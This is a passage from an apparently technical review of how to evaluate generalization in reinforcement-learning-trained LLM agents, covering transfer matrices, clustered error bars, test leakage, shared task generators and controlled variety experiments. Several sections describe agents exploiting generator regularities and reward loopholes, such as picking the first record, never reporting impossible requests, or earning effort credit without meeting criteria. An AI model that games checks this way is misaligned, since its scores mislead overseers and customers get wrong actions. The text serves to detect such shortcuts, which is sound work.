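| TextCraft | −0.8 / +9.7 | −1.5 / +1.0 | (+59.4 / +47.3) | −2.2 / +4.9 | +1.9 / +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +6.6 / +5.7 | −0.2 / −1.6 | +10.4 / +2.5 | (+78.6 / +65.4) | +2.9 / +5.9 |
| BabyAI | +13.1 / −18.3 | −1.0 / −1.8 | +2.3 / +5.6 | −8.7 / +1.6 | (+24.7 / +21.8) |

Gains on the five training environments averaged 50.7 points for the 3B model, which gained 78.62 on ALFWorld, and 41.5 points for the 7B model. On the other environments, the average gains were only 3.32 and 3.44 points. A developer who tested only within each training environment would have seen gains more than ten times as large.

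The individual changes behind these small averages vary a lot. Of the 40 changes on environments other than the one used for training, 28 are positive and 12 are negative. In six of the 20 pairs of training and test environments, one model's score rose while the other's fell. The test sets contain only 90 to 400 tasks, so some scores have a standard error of up to five points. Many of the changes could therefore be noise, and 18 of them are smaller than three points. The 7B model's average gain also depends heavily on BabyAI, where training on other environments added 10.6 points on average. Without BabyAI as a test environment, the model's average gain is 1.7 points.

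Xi and colleagues also report an overall average that is misleading because it includes the training environment. After BabyAI training, the 7B model's overall average rose by 1.77 points, although its scores on the other four environments fell by 3.23 points on average. The abstract calls transfer to unseen environments "weaker". The conference version, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, calls it "unstable", which fits the matrix better.

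Separate groups built the five environments, but Xi and colleagues took the tasks from one suite, AgentGym, and trained and tested the agents in one framework. The held-out scores therefore don't show whether the agents could handle a different framework. The small positive average may also not hold for other models, since in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* most scores outside the training environment fell.

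### Search skills and action lists

SearchQA training raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18.48 points, the largest gain on any unseen environment. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the environments' shared structure, since both require the agent to write a search query and pick out relevant facts from long results. In one example, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar and chose the wrong kind of product, while the model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and found the right one.

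This is useful learning, because shopping in WebShop requires searching. But the shared need to search makes WebShop a fairly close test for an agent trained on SearchQA, even though one involves products and the other trivia. Training on WebShop, however, raised SearchQA scores by only about two points. A single similarity score for two environments would not show this difference, because transfer can be much stronger in one direction than in the other.

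The largest fall was also on WebShop, where the 7B model's score dropped from 28.59% to 10.25% after BabyAI training. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on this list and then struggled to choose valid actions without it. Some of their other results fit this explanation. For example, a model trained on TextCraft scored 38.30% on WebShop, but 23.00% after further training on BabyAI.

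The 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.30% to 28.36% even though it trained with the same lists, which is harder to explain. A larger model might learn to rely on the list more, or one of the two training runs might be unusual.

In a Stanford course report, Hana Liu and Alfred Sjöqvist tested the explanation by training two versions of the 3B model on BabyAI, one with the list at every turn and one with only fixed examples of valid actions. Both scored 1.3% on ALFWorld, the same as the untrained model. Removing the list at test time lowered the BabyAI score from 32.1% to 27.3% for the model trained with it, and from 27.3% to 18.8% for the untrained model. The larger drop for the untrained model counts against the idea that training creates a dependence on the list.

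This is weak evidence, however, because Liu and Sjöqvist ran each version once, and training added only about five points on BabyAI, compared with 24.7 in the original study. ALFWorld scores were already too close to zero to reveal a fall. They also didn't test WebShop or the 7B model, where the fall occurred. A more direct test would give the 7B model a list of valid actions in WebShop and see whether its score recovers.

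### Training on several environments

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model on one environment and then on another, in all 20 possible orders. Its score on the first environment fell by only 2.0 points on average, and the largest drop was 9.3 points, on TextCraft after SearchQA training. On the second environment, 15 of the 20 final scores were lower than after training on that environment alone, and the average across all 20 was 2.3 points lower. Xi and colleagues nevertheless describe sequential training as matching or exceeding ordinary training on the second environment.

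Training on a second environment hardly changed the average result on unseen environments. After two environments, the model scored an average of 3.8 points higher than the untrained model on the remaining three, compared with 3.4 points higher after one. But the results varied greatly by pair. Training on ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised the other three scores by an average of 15.1 points, while training on ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered them by an average of 4.9.

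The TextCraft score also differed with the order of training. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a score of 40.63%, while the reverse order gave 25.00%. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it a good first stage before SearchQA, which has stricter rules and less feedback. This is plausible, but with one reported result per order, the difference could also be chance.

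Finally, they trained the model on all five environments, either in sequence or with all the tasks mixed at random. The two methods gave similar final scores, although longer sequences caused more forgetting on ALFWorld and SearchQA. These results are good evidence that one model can learn all five environments, but they provide no evidence about new ones, because none of the five was left out of training. The same five environments could be used to measure generalization to new ones by training on four and testing on the fifth, leaving out each in turn.

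### How many environments a test needs

Problems from one environment tend to succeed or fail together. If an agent misunderstands the library's loan rules, it will probably fail many library problems for the same reason, and the fiftieth failure tells the developer little that the tenth didn't. Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to tests of language models:

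$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{DEFF}}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of problems, $m$ is the number in each environment, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent problems that would carry about the same information. The within-environment correlation $\rho$ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between environments, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains. If the average success rate is 50%, a $\rho$ of 0.2 means that success rates vary across environments with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points.

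If a test has 50 environments with 50 problems each, and $\rho$ is 0.2, the design effect is $1 + 49 \times 0.2 = 10.8$. The 2,500 problems then provide as much information as about 231 independent ones. The table compares this design with others, again assuming a success rate of 50%.

| Environments | Problems in each | Total problems | Effective number | Standard error (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
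| 5 | 500 | 2,500 | 25 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 179 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 231 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 500 | 25,000 | 248 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 25 | 2,500 | 431 | 2.4 |
| 250 | 10 | 2,500 | 893 | 1.7 |

With 50 environments, the effective number of problems cannot exceed 50/0.2 = 250, however many problems the developer adds. Going from 50 problems per environment to 500 costs ten times as much to run and hardly reduces the error. Spreading the original 2,500 problems over 250 environments instead halves the error. Writing an environment usually costs more than writing a problem, so the best design depends on both costs. However, ten problems in each of 50 environments already give most of the information available from those 50.

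The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and the answer is sensitive to it. With a $\rho$ of 0.05, the 2,500 problems would be worth about 725 independent ones, and with 0.5 they would be worth 98. A developer can estimate $\rho$ from a pilot run, or skip it and calculate the error directly from the results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a clustered standard error:

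$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} (s_{ic} - \bar{s})(s_{jc} - \bar{s})}$$

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, $s_{ic}$ is the score on problem $i$ in environment $c$, and $\bar{s}$ is the overall mean. The added sum is large when scores on problems from the same environment tend to fall on the same side of the mean. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered error was only 10% larger than the ordinary one, so the size of the correction has to be estimated from data.

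This formula needs a reasonable number of environments. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, puts the standard minimum at about 50 clusters and warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, a nominal 5% significance test can give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. With only five environments, publishing the whole transfer matrix is better than publishing an average with an error bar.

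Repeated attempts at the same tasks make the average score more precise, but they can't replace new tasks. Eight attempts at each of BabyAI's 90 test tasks produce 720 results, and treating these as results from 720 independent tasks would understate the error. In an example where the chance of solving a task is spread evenly between 0 and 1, Miller calculates that a second attempt at each task cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and that no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

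To compare a trained agent with the untrained model, Miller recommends subtracting their scores problem by problem and applying the clustered formula to the differences. This usually gives a smaller standard error, because the same problems tend to be hard for both models. The differences can still cluster if training helps in some environments and hurts in others, as it did in the transfer matrix.

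These calculations all assume that the environments are independent draws from the population the developer cares about. If one team or generator wrote all 50, the results could also be correlated across environments, which would lower the effective number further.

### Choices that leak the test

A developer can keep every test environment out of training and still let information from the test shape the agent. This happens most simply when the developer tries several learning rates or training mixes and keeps the one that scores best on the test environments. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which studies image classifiers that must work on new kinds of data, calls this "oracle" selection and says researchers should disclose it. The effect can be large. According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021),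 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that most of the gains from specialized methods on Colored MNIST (handwritten digits with color as a misleading clue) vanished when researchers stopped using the test environment to choose models.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) measures possible leakage as the difference in test score between oracle selection and selection on data like the training data. This difference shrank as the researchers added test domains, because it is harder to find settings that happen to suit many domains than settings that suit one. This is another reason to prefer more environments over more problems in each.

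Picking a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training) causes the same problem. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent errors of two points, the highest score will be about three points too high on average. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) measured this effect in reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Choosing each run's highest-scoring checkpoint, instead of stopping every run at the same training budget, added 1.98 points to the baselines' scores and 1.71 to those of the paper's own methods. The comparison between methods still held, but a bias of that size would be more than half the average gain that Xi and colleagues found on unseen environments. The paper notes that most studies in this area don't specify how they chose a checkpoint.

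*AIPO* (2026), on training models to reason, describes a cleaner procedure. It sets aside part of the training data for validation, scores every method on that data every ten steps, and never uses the test sets to choose a checkpoint. If the claim is about new environments, however, validation tasks from the training environments may favor an agent that has specialized too much. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* considers reserving a separate environment only for validation.

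Dropping environments after seeing the results is harder to detect. Suppose an agent solves 60% of the problems in 40 test environments and none in the other ten, for an average of 48%. If the developer concludes that the ten are broken and removes them, the average rises to 60%. Some may really be broken, but others may be environments where the agent's habits fail, and those are the most informative. The developer should check that every environment is solvable before testing the agent, preferably with a written solution. Filtering by what the developer's own model can solve would remove the cases that are hardest for it. If an environment crashes later, the developer can report the score both with and without it.

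Developers have the least control over the data the base model was trained on before reinforcement learning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. For more than half of the questions, the model accurately reconstructed the remaining 40%. With such a model, reinforcement learning could appear to improve reasoning when part of the gain comes from better recall of answers.

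The models in the transfer matrix belong to the same Qwen2.5 series, and all five environments were public before its release, but this doesn't show that the models had memorized any of the tasks. Subtracting the untrained model's score removes some of the effect of earlier exposure, but not any improvement in recall from training. Developers can run the same completion test on their task descriptions and add environments written after the model's training data ended. Neither step rules out earlier exposure, because a model could have memorized a solution without the wording of its task, and a new environment could follow an old public template.

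## Tracing shared generators and authors between training and test

A test environment can come from the same program that generated the training set, even if it was absent from training and is too recent for the base model to have read about. A generator or a team repeats certain choices in everything it makes, and an agent can learn those choices as well as how to do the tasks.

### What a common origin leaves behind

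Suppose the generator of the four service desks in the example set writes every task in the same way. It picks an operation, creates the record the operation needs, adds other records, writes the customer's request and saves the correct final database. None of these steps depends on whether the desk handles orders or loans, so the desks could share all the regularities below.

| Regularity | How the generator produces it | What an agent could learn |
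|---|---|---|
| Solution length | Every task has one or two lookups and one change | Stop after the first change |
| Solvability | The generator creates whatever the task needs | Never tell a customer that a request is impossible |
| Database schema | Every record has a `status` field | Edit `status` and ignore related fields |
| Distractors | The other records come after the target | Choose the record with the lowest number |
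| Verifier tolerance | The verifier ignores the notes field | Leave out notes that staff would need |
| Phrasing | Requests reuse the verb in the tool's name | Match words without working out what the customer wants |

An agent with all six habits could train on the retail desk and score perfectly on the library desk, but it might still do badly with a customer who writes "I've changed my mind about the kettle" after the kettle has shipped.

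Real pipelines create some of these regularities for good reasons. In *Agent World Model*, for example, the language model fills each database so that the agent can complete every task from the start, and it adds tables and tools only when a task needs them. Without these rules, many tasks would never produce a reward, but the rules also mean that the pipeline never deliberately asks for something impossible. Bugs make some tasks impossible by accident. Wang and colleagues used two language models to review 100 of the environments, and the reviews put the share of tasks blocked by bugs at 14.0% and 11.5%. An agent that correctly reports such a bug still earns a reward of zero.

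### Why text searches miss it

Searching for repeated text or code is the obvious way to look for shared structure. Wang and colleagues used software that compares program structure to check the code of all 1,000 environments, and found no duplicated functions between any two. They also computed the Jaccard similarity of the tool names, which is the number of names two environments share divided by the number of different names in both. The average was 0.004. With about 35 tools in each environment, that is roughly one shared name for every four pairs.

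This is good evidence that the pipeline doesn't copy and paste code. However, all 1,000 environments share a web framework as well as a database type and protocol, and the agent must start every episode by calling a tool named `list_tools`. A search for duplicate functions doesn't detect these similarities. The highest overlap in the individual words and symbols of the code was 0.324, which the paper says may come from shared programming keywords.

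The service desks show how comparing tool names can fail. The retail and library desks perform the same four operations under different tool names, such as "list orders" and "list loans", so the Jaccard similarity of their tool names is 0. If a developer first replaces "customer" and "member" with "person", and "order" and "loan" with "record", the similarity is 1. Even then, the comparison would miss regularities such as solution length or the position of the right record, because these appear only across many tasks.

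### GUI-Genesis and its two tests

In *GUI-GENESIS*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained agents to operate phone apps from screenshots, then tested the same agents on both generated apps and real software. They collected 969 training instructions and 149 test instructions for mini-apps inside WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. A weaker agent attempted each task in the real mini-app, and a code model used the recorded screenshots to write a small imitation app for that task. The code model also wrote a function that computes the reward from the imitation app's internal state.

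The same design rules applied to all 1,118 imitation apps. They fixed the screen size, called for modern styling frameworks, replaced network services with a local database and required distractors beside the target items. The distractors are meant to stop an agent from succeeding by picking the only item on the page, but one model wrote them all under one instruction, so they may follow a pattern. The model also wrote a script to check that each task had a working solution, and retried up to five times if the check failed. About 17% of the apps failed every time, and the researchers kept the last version of those apps.

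Cao and colleagues trained agents on 240, 480 and 969 imitation apps and tested them on 149 more from the same generator. Success rose with each increase in training apps. They took this to suggest that the number of environments, not their realism, was limiting performance. The experiment can't support the claim about realism, because the test apps probably differ from real apps in the same ways the training apps do.

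The researchers also tested the same 149 instructions in the live mini-apps, where human annotators judged success. They report these results for the agent trained on all 969 apps but not for agents trained on the two smaller sets. The table shows success rates in percent. The rates for the imitation apps come from the generated reward functions.

| Training | Imitation apps | Live apps |
|---|---:|---:|
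| No reinforcement learning | 38.93 | 36.91 |
| Live apps, judged by a model | 44.30 | 40.94 |
| Imitation apps, judged by a model | 47.65 | 41.61 |
| Imitation apps, judged by code | 48.99 | 42.28 |

Training on imitation apps with code rewards added 10.1 points (15 of 149 tasks) on the generator's own test and 5.4 points (eight of 149 tasks) in the live apps. The abstract's figure of 14.54% is the relative gain in the live apps. Compared with training in the live apps, training on the imitations led to seven more solved tasks on the generator's own test but only two more in the live apps.

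The four agents rank in the same order on both tests, so the generator's own test may be a reasonable way to choose between training methods, but it seems less reliable for estimating the size of a gain. The live test isn't fully independent either, since the researchers selected all the instructions and separated them by task. They don't describe separating them by app, so an agent could have trained on an imitation of an app it was later tested on.

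### Agent World Model on other teams' benchmarks

Wang and colleagues trained agents on 526 of their environments and tested them on three benchmarks from other teams, so the test tasks did not come from their own generator. BFCLv3 tests function calling, *τ²-bench* simulates customer service, and MCP-Universe uses real online services. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model and for a model trained on the *EnvScaler* environments.

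| Training | BFCLv3 | *τ²-bench* | MCP-Universe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| *EnvScaler* | 36.8 | 39.4 | 5.6 |
| *Agent World Model* | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |

Gains on all three benchmarks are much stronger evidence of generalization than gains on a held-out set from the same pipeline would be. But training and testing shared a tool interface. In training, the agent used two general tools, one to list the environment's tools and one to call a tool by name. The researchers converted the benchmarks to use the same two tools. They wanted to measure the ability to solve tasks instead of compliance with a format, but only the trained agent had practiced the interface.

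The results by difficulty suggest that this mattered. On BFCLv3, the untrained model scored 53.6% on simple tasks and 60.0% on medium ones, so something other than difficulty was probably causing failures. Training added 26.7 points on the simple tasks, 15.3 on the medium ones and 1.1 on the hard ones. An agent that had mainly learned to use the interface would show a similar pattern. The gains on *τ²-bench* were more even, from 9.3 points on simple tasks to 4.5 on hard ones. Running the benchmarks in their original formats would help show whether the agent had mainly learned the interface.

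*EnvScaler* did best on *τ²-bench* but lowered the scores on the other two benchmarks. Wang and colleagues, who work on a competing project, suggest that the existing tasks *EnvScaler* used to build its environments may overlap with *τ²-bench*. This is plausible, but if the *EnvScaler* model also had to use the two general tools, an unfamiliar interface could explain part of its fall on BFCLv3.

The tests also give mixed evidence about solvability. In BFCLv3's hallucination category, calling a tool is sometimes the wrong response. After training on *Agent World Model*, the 8-billion-parameter model's score in this category fell from 76.4 to 70.8, while the scores of a smaller and a larger model barely changed. The paper attributes the drop to its format reward, which encourages tool use and penalizes refusals, but training only on tasks meant to be possible could have the same effect. However,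 the *EnvScaler* model improved to 90.3 in this category, so training in generated environments doesn't always make an agent more likely to call tools when it shouldn't.

### Partial overlap with outside benchmarks

Some tests share only some parts with training, so they fall between tests from the same generator and fully independent ones. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*. They work at Surge AI, which makes training environments, and trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 office-style tasks that use spreadsheets, calendars, browsers and other software. They held out 40 tasks from the same collection but treated the result only as a check that training had worked, because an agent could exploit the same tools, graders and templates in both sets.

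| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 held-out tasks | 10.0 | 27.5 | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon | 22.2 | 31.8 | 9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5 | 26.3 | 5.8 |
| *τ²-bench* | 54.8 | 60.1 | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 | 55.7 | 59.2 | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9 | 47.7 | 2.8 |

Toolathlon is another team's benchmark of long tasks that use many tools. None of its tasks were used in training, but the training collection was inspired by it and reused some of its server code and tool definitions. Toolathlon scores also influenced the choice of base model and of the model that supplied example solutions. Training improved scores most on the company's own held-out tasks, less on Toolathlon, and least on the other four benchmarks, where the average gain was 4.4 points.

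Shared structure would produce this order, but that isn't proof that it did. Toolathlon also involves the same kind of work as the training tasks, so the agent may have got better at that work. The 17.5-point gain is seven tasks out of 40, with a standard error of about eight points. Mehta and colleagues ran the full training only once.

The case also shows why a claim that training and test sets are separate needs details. An earlier web article by Surge AI describes Toolathlon as disjoint from the training set and doesn't mention the reused code. Both accounts can be true, since one could be about tasks and the other about tools, but a reader of the article would have thought the benchmark more independent than it was.

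Two studies of terminal tasks also differ in whether the test shares the training generator. *Endless Terminals* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on generated command-line tasks and raised its score on held-out tasks from the same generator from 10.7% to 53.3%. *SETA* (2026) generated over 4,500 terminal environments and tested on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which a separate team made. Training raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 40% to 43%. The studies used different models and training sets, which could explain most of the gap between gains of about 43 points and three points. *Endless Terminals* also reports that its gains carry over to benchmarks that people wrote. Still, a developer who saw only the same-generator result could easily expect too much from terminal training.

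Some papers report sizable gains on independent tests. *CrossEnv* (2026) used 2,954 training records and reports gains of 7.0 to 9.2 points for an 8-billion-parameter model on three outside benchmarks, but smaller gains on interactive tool use. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) reports improvements of 4.5% to 7.4% on three outside benchmarks after training in a single simulated company. *Tmax* (2026) used 13,565 generated terminal environments and reports improvement even on AIME, a mathematics competition. A shared terminal template could hardly explain a gain in mathematics, so agents can learn something general from one generator.

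### Recording who made each part

An audit of a claim can start with a provenance table, which lists who made the training set, who made the test, and which parts the two share. The table below covers the main cases discussed above.

| Test | Maker of the training set | Maker of the test | Parts that coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, imitation apps | Their generator | The same generator | Code model, design rules, reward functions, source of instructions |
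| Cao and colleagues, live apps | Their generator | App developers; the researchers chose the tasks | Source of instructions, app platform |
| Wang and colleagues, three benchmarks | Their generator, using GPT-5 | Three other teams | Two general tools |
| Mehta and colleagues, held-out tasks | Surge AI | Surge AI | Task collection, tools, style of grader |
| Mehta and colleagues, Toolathlon | Surge AI | Toolathlon's team | Some server code and tool definitions |
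| *Endless Terminals*, held-out tasks | Its generator | The same generator | Generator, including its verification tests |
| *SETA*, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Its generator | Terminal-Bench's team | Command-line work |

Most of this information is available only from the developer. The overlap statement by Mehta and colleagues is a good published example because it covers the tasks, reused code, and the influence of benchmark scores on early choices. The table should also name the model that judged the attempts. GPT-5 wrote the environments in *Agent World Model* and also judged success during training, so the same standard for a finished task could shape both the environments and the judgments.

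The next step is to search for shared templates, code and source data. Wang and colleagues published a method for comparing code, although they applied it within the training set. An auditor would replace topic words with placeholders, then compare training environments with test environments. For software repair, the auditor should also compare repository names, since an agent trained on a project has already learned its layout and test style.

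Source data can overlap in less obvious ways. The scenarios in *Agent World Model* include imitations of GitHub and Notion, and some MCP-Universe tasks use the real services. Wang and colleagues left those tasks out because they require a login, and leaving them out also happened to remove the overlap.

The auditor can also compare properties that a text search would miss: the number of calls in the shortest solution, the share of impossible requests, the number of distractors and the position of the correct record. Suppose 95% of the tasks in both training and test take three or four calls, while real customer requests take between one and twelve. Training and test then share a narrow range of solution lengths, even if they have no words in common. These comparisons follow from the argument about constant features and need no training runs.

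### Holding out a whole pipeline

The example set shows how much the choice of what to hold out can matter. Suppose a developer trains on seven of the eight environments, tests on the eighth, and repeats this until each environment has been the test once. With invented numbers, each service desk gains 20 points and each of the other four environments gains 3. The mean is

$$\frac{4 \times 20 + 4 \times 3}{8} = 11.5$$

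However, when the retail desk is held out for testing, the airline, bank and library desks are still in the training set. If the developer trains on just the other four environments instead, the score on each desk might rise by only 3 points. The results for the other four don't change, because each was already the only environment from its pipeline.

| Tested environment | Gain with one environment held out | Gain with its whole pipeline held out |
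|---|---:|---:|
| Each service desk | 20 | 3 |
| Each of the other four | 3 | 3 |
| Mean of all eight | 11.5 | 3 |

Both means are valid estimates. The 11.5 is the expected gain on a new environment if half of all new environments come from the generator used in training, while the 3 is the expected gain on an environment from an unfamiliar pipeline. The 3 is invented, but a much smaller gain on unfamiliar environments is realistic, since *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* found smaller gains outside the training environment, and sometimes losses. Giving each of the five pipelines equal weight in the first test would lower its mean to 6.4, but that mean would still include the 20-point gain that depends on the shared generator.

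Removing the generator also leaves four training environments instead of seven, which could lower the gain by itself. To separate the two effects, the developer can train on four environments again, one other service desk and three of the separately built ones, and test on the retail desk. If the gain returns to nearly 20 points, the drop came from removing the other desks, not from the smaller training set.

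Published work approximates this step by testing on other teams' benchmarks. This is valuable, but it usually changes the topic, difficulty and interface along with the pipeline. The argument implies a controlled version, which removes one pipeline and keeps everything else fixed. Changing only the language model inside a generator probably isn't enough. Wang and colleagues ran their pipeline with GPT-5, Claude and Qwen, and the average distance between environments stayed between 0.31 and 0.35. They conclude that diversity comes from the pipeline's design and not from the model, and the pipeline's regularities may come from its design too.

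### Rebuilding tasks and running trivial policies

A smaller gain on another team's benchmark has several possible explanations, since that benchmark may also differ from the training set in difficulty. An independent team can rule out most of them by rebuilding some of the original test tasks. The team would receive only each task's purpose, such as "a customer wants to cancel an order that has already shipped", and the shop's written rules, and would write its own database, tools, request and verifier. If the trained agent gains 20 points on the original tasks and 5 on the rebuilt ones, about 15 points of the original gain probably depend on how the first team built its tasks.

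The two tests by Cao and colleagues are close to a published example, since they use the same instructions in two sets of apps. The gain was 4.7 points smaller in the live apps, but with 149 tasks, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of about eight points if we treat the four scores as independent. Using the same tasks throughout should reduce that error, but we would need the results for each task to calculate by how much. At a success rate of around 50%, the same calculation gives an error of about 14 points for 50 rebuilt tasks and five points for 400, so a small rebuild can detect only a large effect.

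The last step is to write trivial scripted policies that each use one suspected regularity and ignore the rest of the task. One script might cancel the first record in the list, and another might pick the tool whose name shares a verb with the request. If the first-record script solves 60% of a held-out test, a trained agent's 75% is much weaker evidence of generalization. The script's success doesn't prove that the agent uses the same regularity, so the developer should then test the agent on tasks where the script fails. If a script scores low, that rules out only the regularity it uses, and the test may still contain others.

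The baseline agent in *CoinRun* serves a similar purpose in a video game. The same argument supports applying the method to generated tools and databases. For example, such a script could reveal that the reward Mehta and colleagues used in training let agents earn credit for effort when they met less than half of a task's criteria. An agent that made six tool calls, used at least four different tools, and ended normally would earn 0.40 out of 1 without meeting any criterion. The researchers disclose this rule, which they used only in training, and say that it may explain part of the improvement in attempting and finishing tasks. They didn't train a version without it.

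### When shared structure is a real skill

A critic could object that this audit discounts useful learning, because real software has conventions too. Many shops keep orders in a database, give each order a status and require a lookup before a change. An agent that learns these conventions from one generator will benefit from them in real software, and a test that removes them would understate its ability. On this view, the 20-point gain on the service desks could be the relevant figure, and the 3-point gain could be a result of testing on grid puzzles and server repairs.

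Some evidence supports this objection. In the study by Mehta and colleagues, the training set had no software-engineering tasks, but the share of attempts at SWE-Bench Pro that included a formal software test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. The agent also repeated less of the information it had already retrieved. The reward criteria didn't include testing, and shared repositories can't explain the change because the training set had no repositories. The agent seems to have carried the habit of checking its work from spreadsheets to code, though it could have learned this by imitating another model's solutions before reinforcement learning began.

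To tell such a skill from a shortcut, a developer can ask how often the regularity holds in deployment and what happens when it doesn't.

| Learned behavior | In deployment | When the regularity fails |
|---|---|---|
| Find a record before changing it | Nearly always useful | The agent wastes a call |
| List the tools at the start | Depends on the harness | The agent wastes a call |
| Assume that every request is possible | Often wrong | The agent makes a change nobody wanted |
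| Choose the first order | Sometimes right | The agent refunds the wrong order |

The first question isn't enough by itself. Suppose a real shop lists the newest order first, and 70% of customers who write in are asking about their newest order. The first-row policy would then succeed 70% of the time in deployment, but the other 30% of customers would get the wrong refund. A developer should therefore measure how common the regularity is in a sample of real requests, and separately test the agent on requests where the regularity doesn't hold. An agent that matches the customer's description will do about equally well whether or not it holds, while the first-row agent will fail nearly every request where it doesn't.

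If the developer's customers all run service desks built from the same template, the 20-point gain is the better forecast. If they run desks that other companies built, 20 and 3 may both be wrong, because the separately built environments in the example set don't include another service desk. The developer would need to test on a service desk that an independent team wrote.

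## Testing whether a more varied training set generalizes better

A good score on an independently built service desk would be evidence that the training worked, but not that variety was the reason, because the agent might have done just as well after the same amount of practice in one environment. To test whether variety helped, a developer has to train several agents that differ only in the variety of their training environments, then give them all the same test.

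### What the comparison has to control

Suppose a developer wants to know whether training on the eight environments in the example set works better than training on the retail desk alone. The table lists what the developer should control and what could explain a higher score for the varied set without those controls.

| Control | Other explanation if the developer omits it |
|---|---|
| Equal compute | The agent trained for longer |
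| Equal number of tasks and attempts | The agent saw more tasks, whichever environments they came from |
| Equal difficulty | More tasks had both successes and failures, so GRPO had more to learn from |
| Several random draws at each size | One very useful environment happened to be in the larger set |
| A test fixed beforehand | The developer picked a test or checkpoint that suited the varied set |
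| Variety changed separately from count | The number of environments mattered, not how different they were |

Some of these controls conflict. Suppose two agents each train on 800 tasks, one entirely at the retail desk and the other on 100 tasks in each of eight environments. If the second agent does worse, it may just have had too little practice in each environment. It makes sense to run the comparison both with a fixed total and with a fixed number of tasks per environment, as Zhu and colleagues did when they found that scores rose and fell as they added image games.

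The difficulty of the training problems can change the result even when the kind of problem stays the same. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on sets of 3,036 coding problems that were all easy, all medium or all hard. Easy problems gave faster early gains, but medium ones did as well or better overall, and hard ones led to much slower learning. A varied set that happened to contain more medium problems could therefore score higher because of their difficulty rather than its variety.

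The need for several draws is easy to underestimate. If held-out scores vary between random draws with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the developer trains on $n$ draws at each size, the difference between two sizes has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

If $\sigma$ is four points, one draw at each size gives an error of 5.7 points, and eight draws give 2.0. The value of $\sigma$ is hypothetical, but real differences between sets of the same size can be large. In the transfer study by Xi and colleagues, the average change on unseen environments differed by 20 points between two pairs of training environments, although the test environments were not quite the same.

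To separate variety from count, the developer needs sets of the same size that differ in variety, and sets of different sizes that are about equally varied. The example set allows a small version:

| Number of environments | One pipeline | Several pipelines |
|---:|---|---|
| 2 | Retail and library desks | Retail desk and grid puzzle |
| 4 | All four service desks | Retail desk, web shop, bug repair and grid puzzle |

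The training sets in each row have the same number of environments but differ in variety. Each step down the left-hand column adds environments but no new pipeline, and only one of the added environments, the bank desk, has a new rule.

### How RLVE builds its environments

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) report one of the clearest tests of environment count. They wrote 400 environments by hand, drawing on sources that include programming competitions, mathematics, classic algorithms and logic puzzles. Each has a prompt template, a program that generates problems at a chosen difficulty, and a verifier. The sorting environment, for example, generates longer lists of numbers as the difficulty rises. If the model puts $x$ of $N$ numbers in the right place, the reward is $(x/N)^{10}$, so a list with eight of ten numbers in place earns about 0.11.

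Many of the environments can check an answer without solving the problem. For an integration problem, for example, the program generates a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate. It then differentiates the model's answer and compares the result with the derivative it gave.

Training starts at difficulty level 0 in every environment. The top level rises by one once the model has made at least 128 attempts at it and succeeded in at least 90% of them. The program draws problems from the four highest levels reached so far. Raising the difficulty helps the comparison because a single environment with a fixed top level eventually becomes too easy and stops providing a learning signal. A larger set of environments could then produce better results just because it took longer to run out of useful problems.

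Zeng and colleagues also measured the effect of this adjustment alone. In separate runs, they trained four models on the same 256 environments with adaptive difficulty and with a fixed range of levels from 0 to 20. After 400 steps, the top levels in the adaptive runs were between 0 and 12, all within the fixed range. The models trained with the fixed range still consistently did worse.

### Training on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments

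For the main comparison, the researchers randomly set aside 50 environments and generated 50 problems from each, giving a test set of 2,500 problems. They then randomly picked 256 of the remaining 350 environments and defined three smaller sets within those 256.

| Size of set | Environments added |
|---:|---|
| 1 | Multiplication |
| 4 | Division, sorting and a game based on Euclid's algorithm |
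| 16 | Twelve more, including shortest paths, logical satisfiability and a geometry problem |
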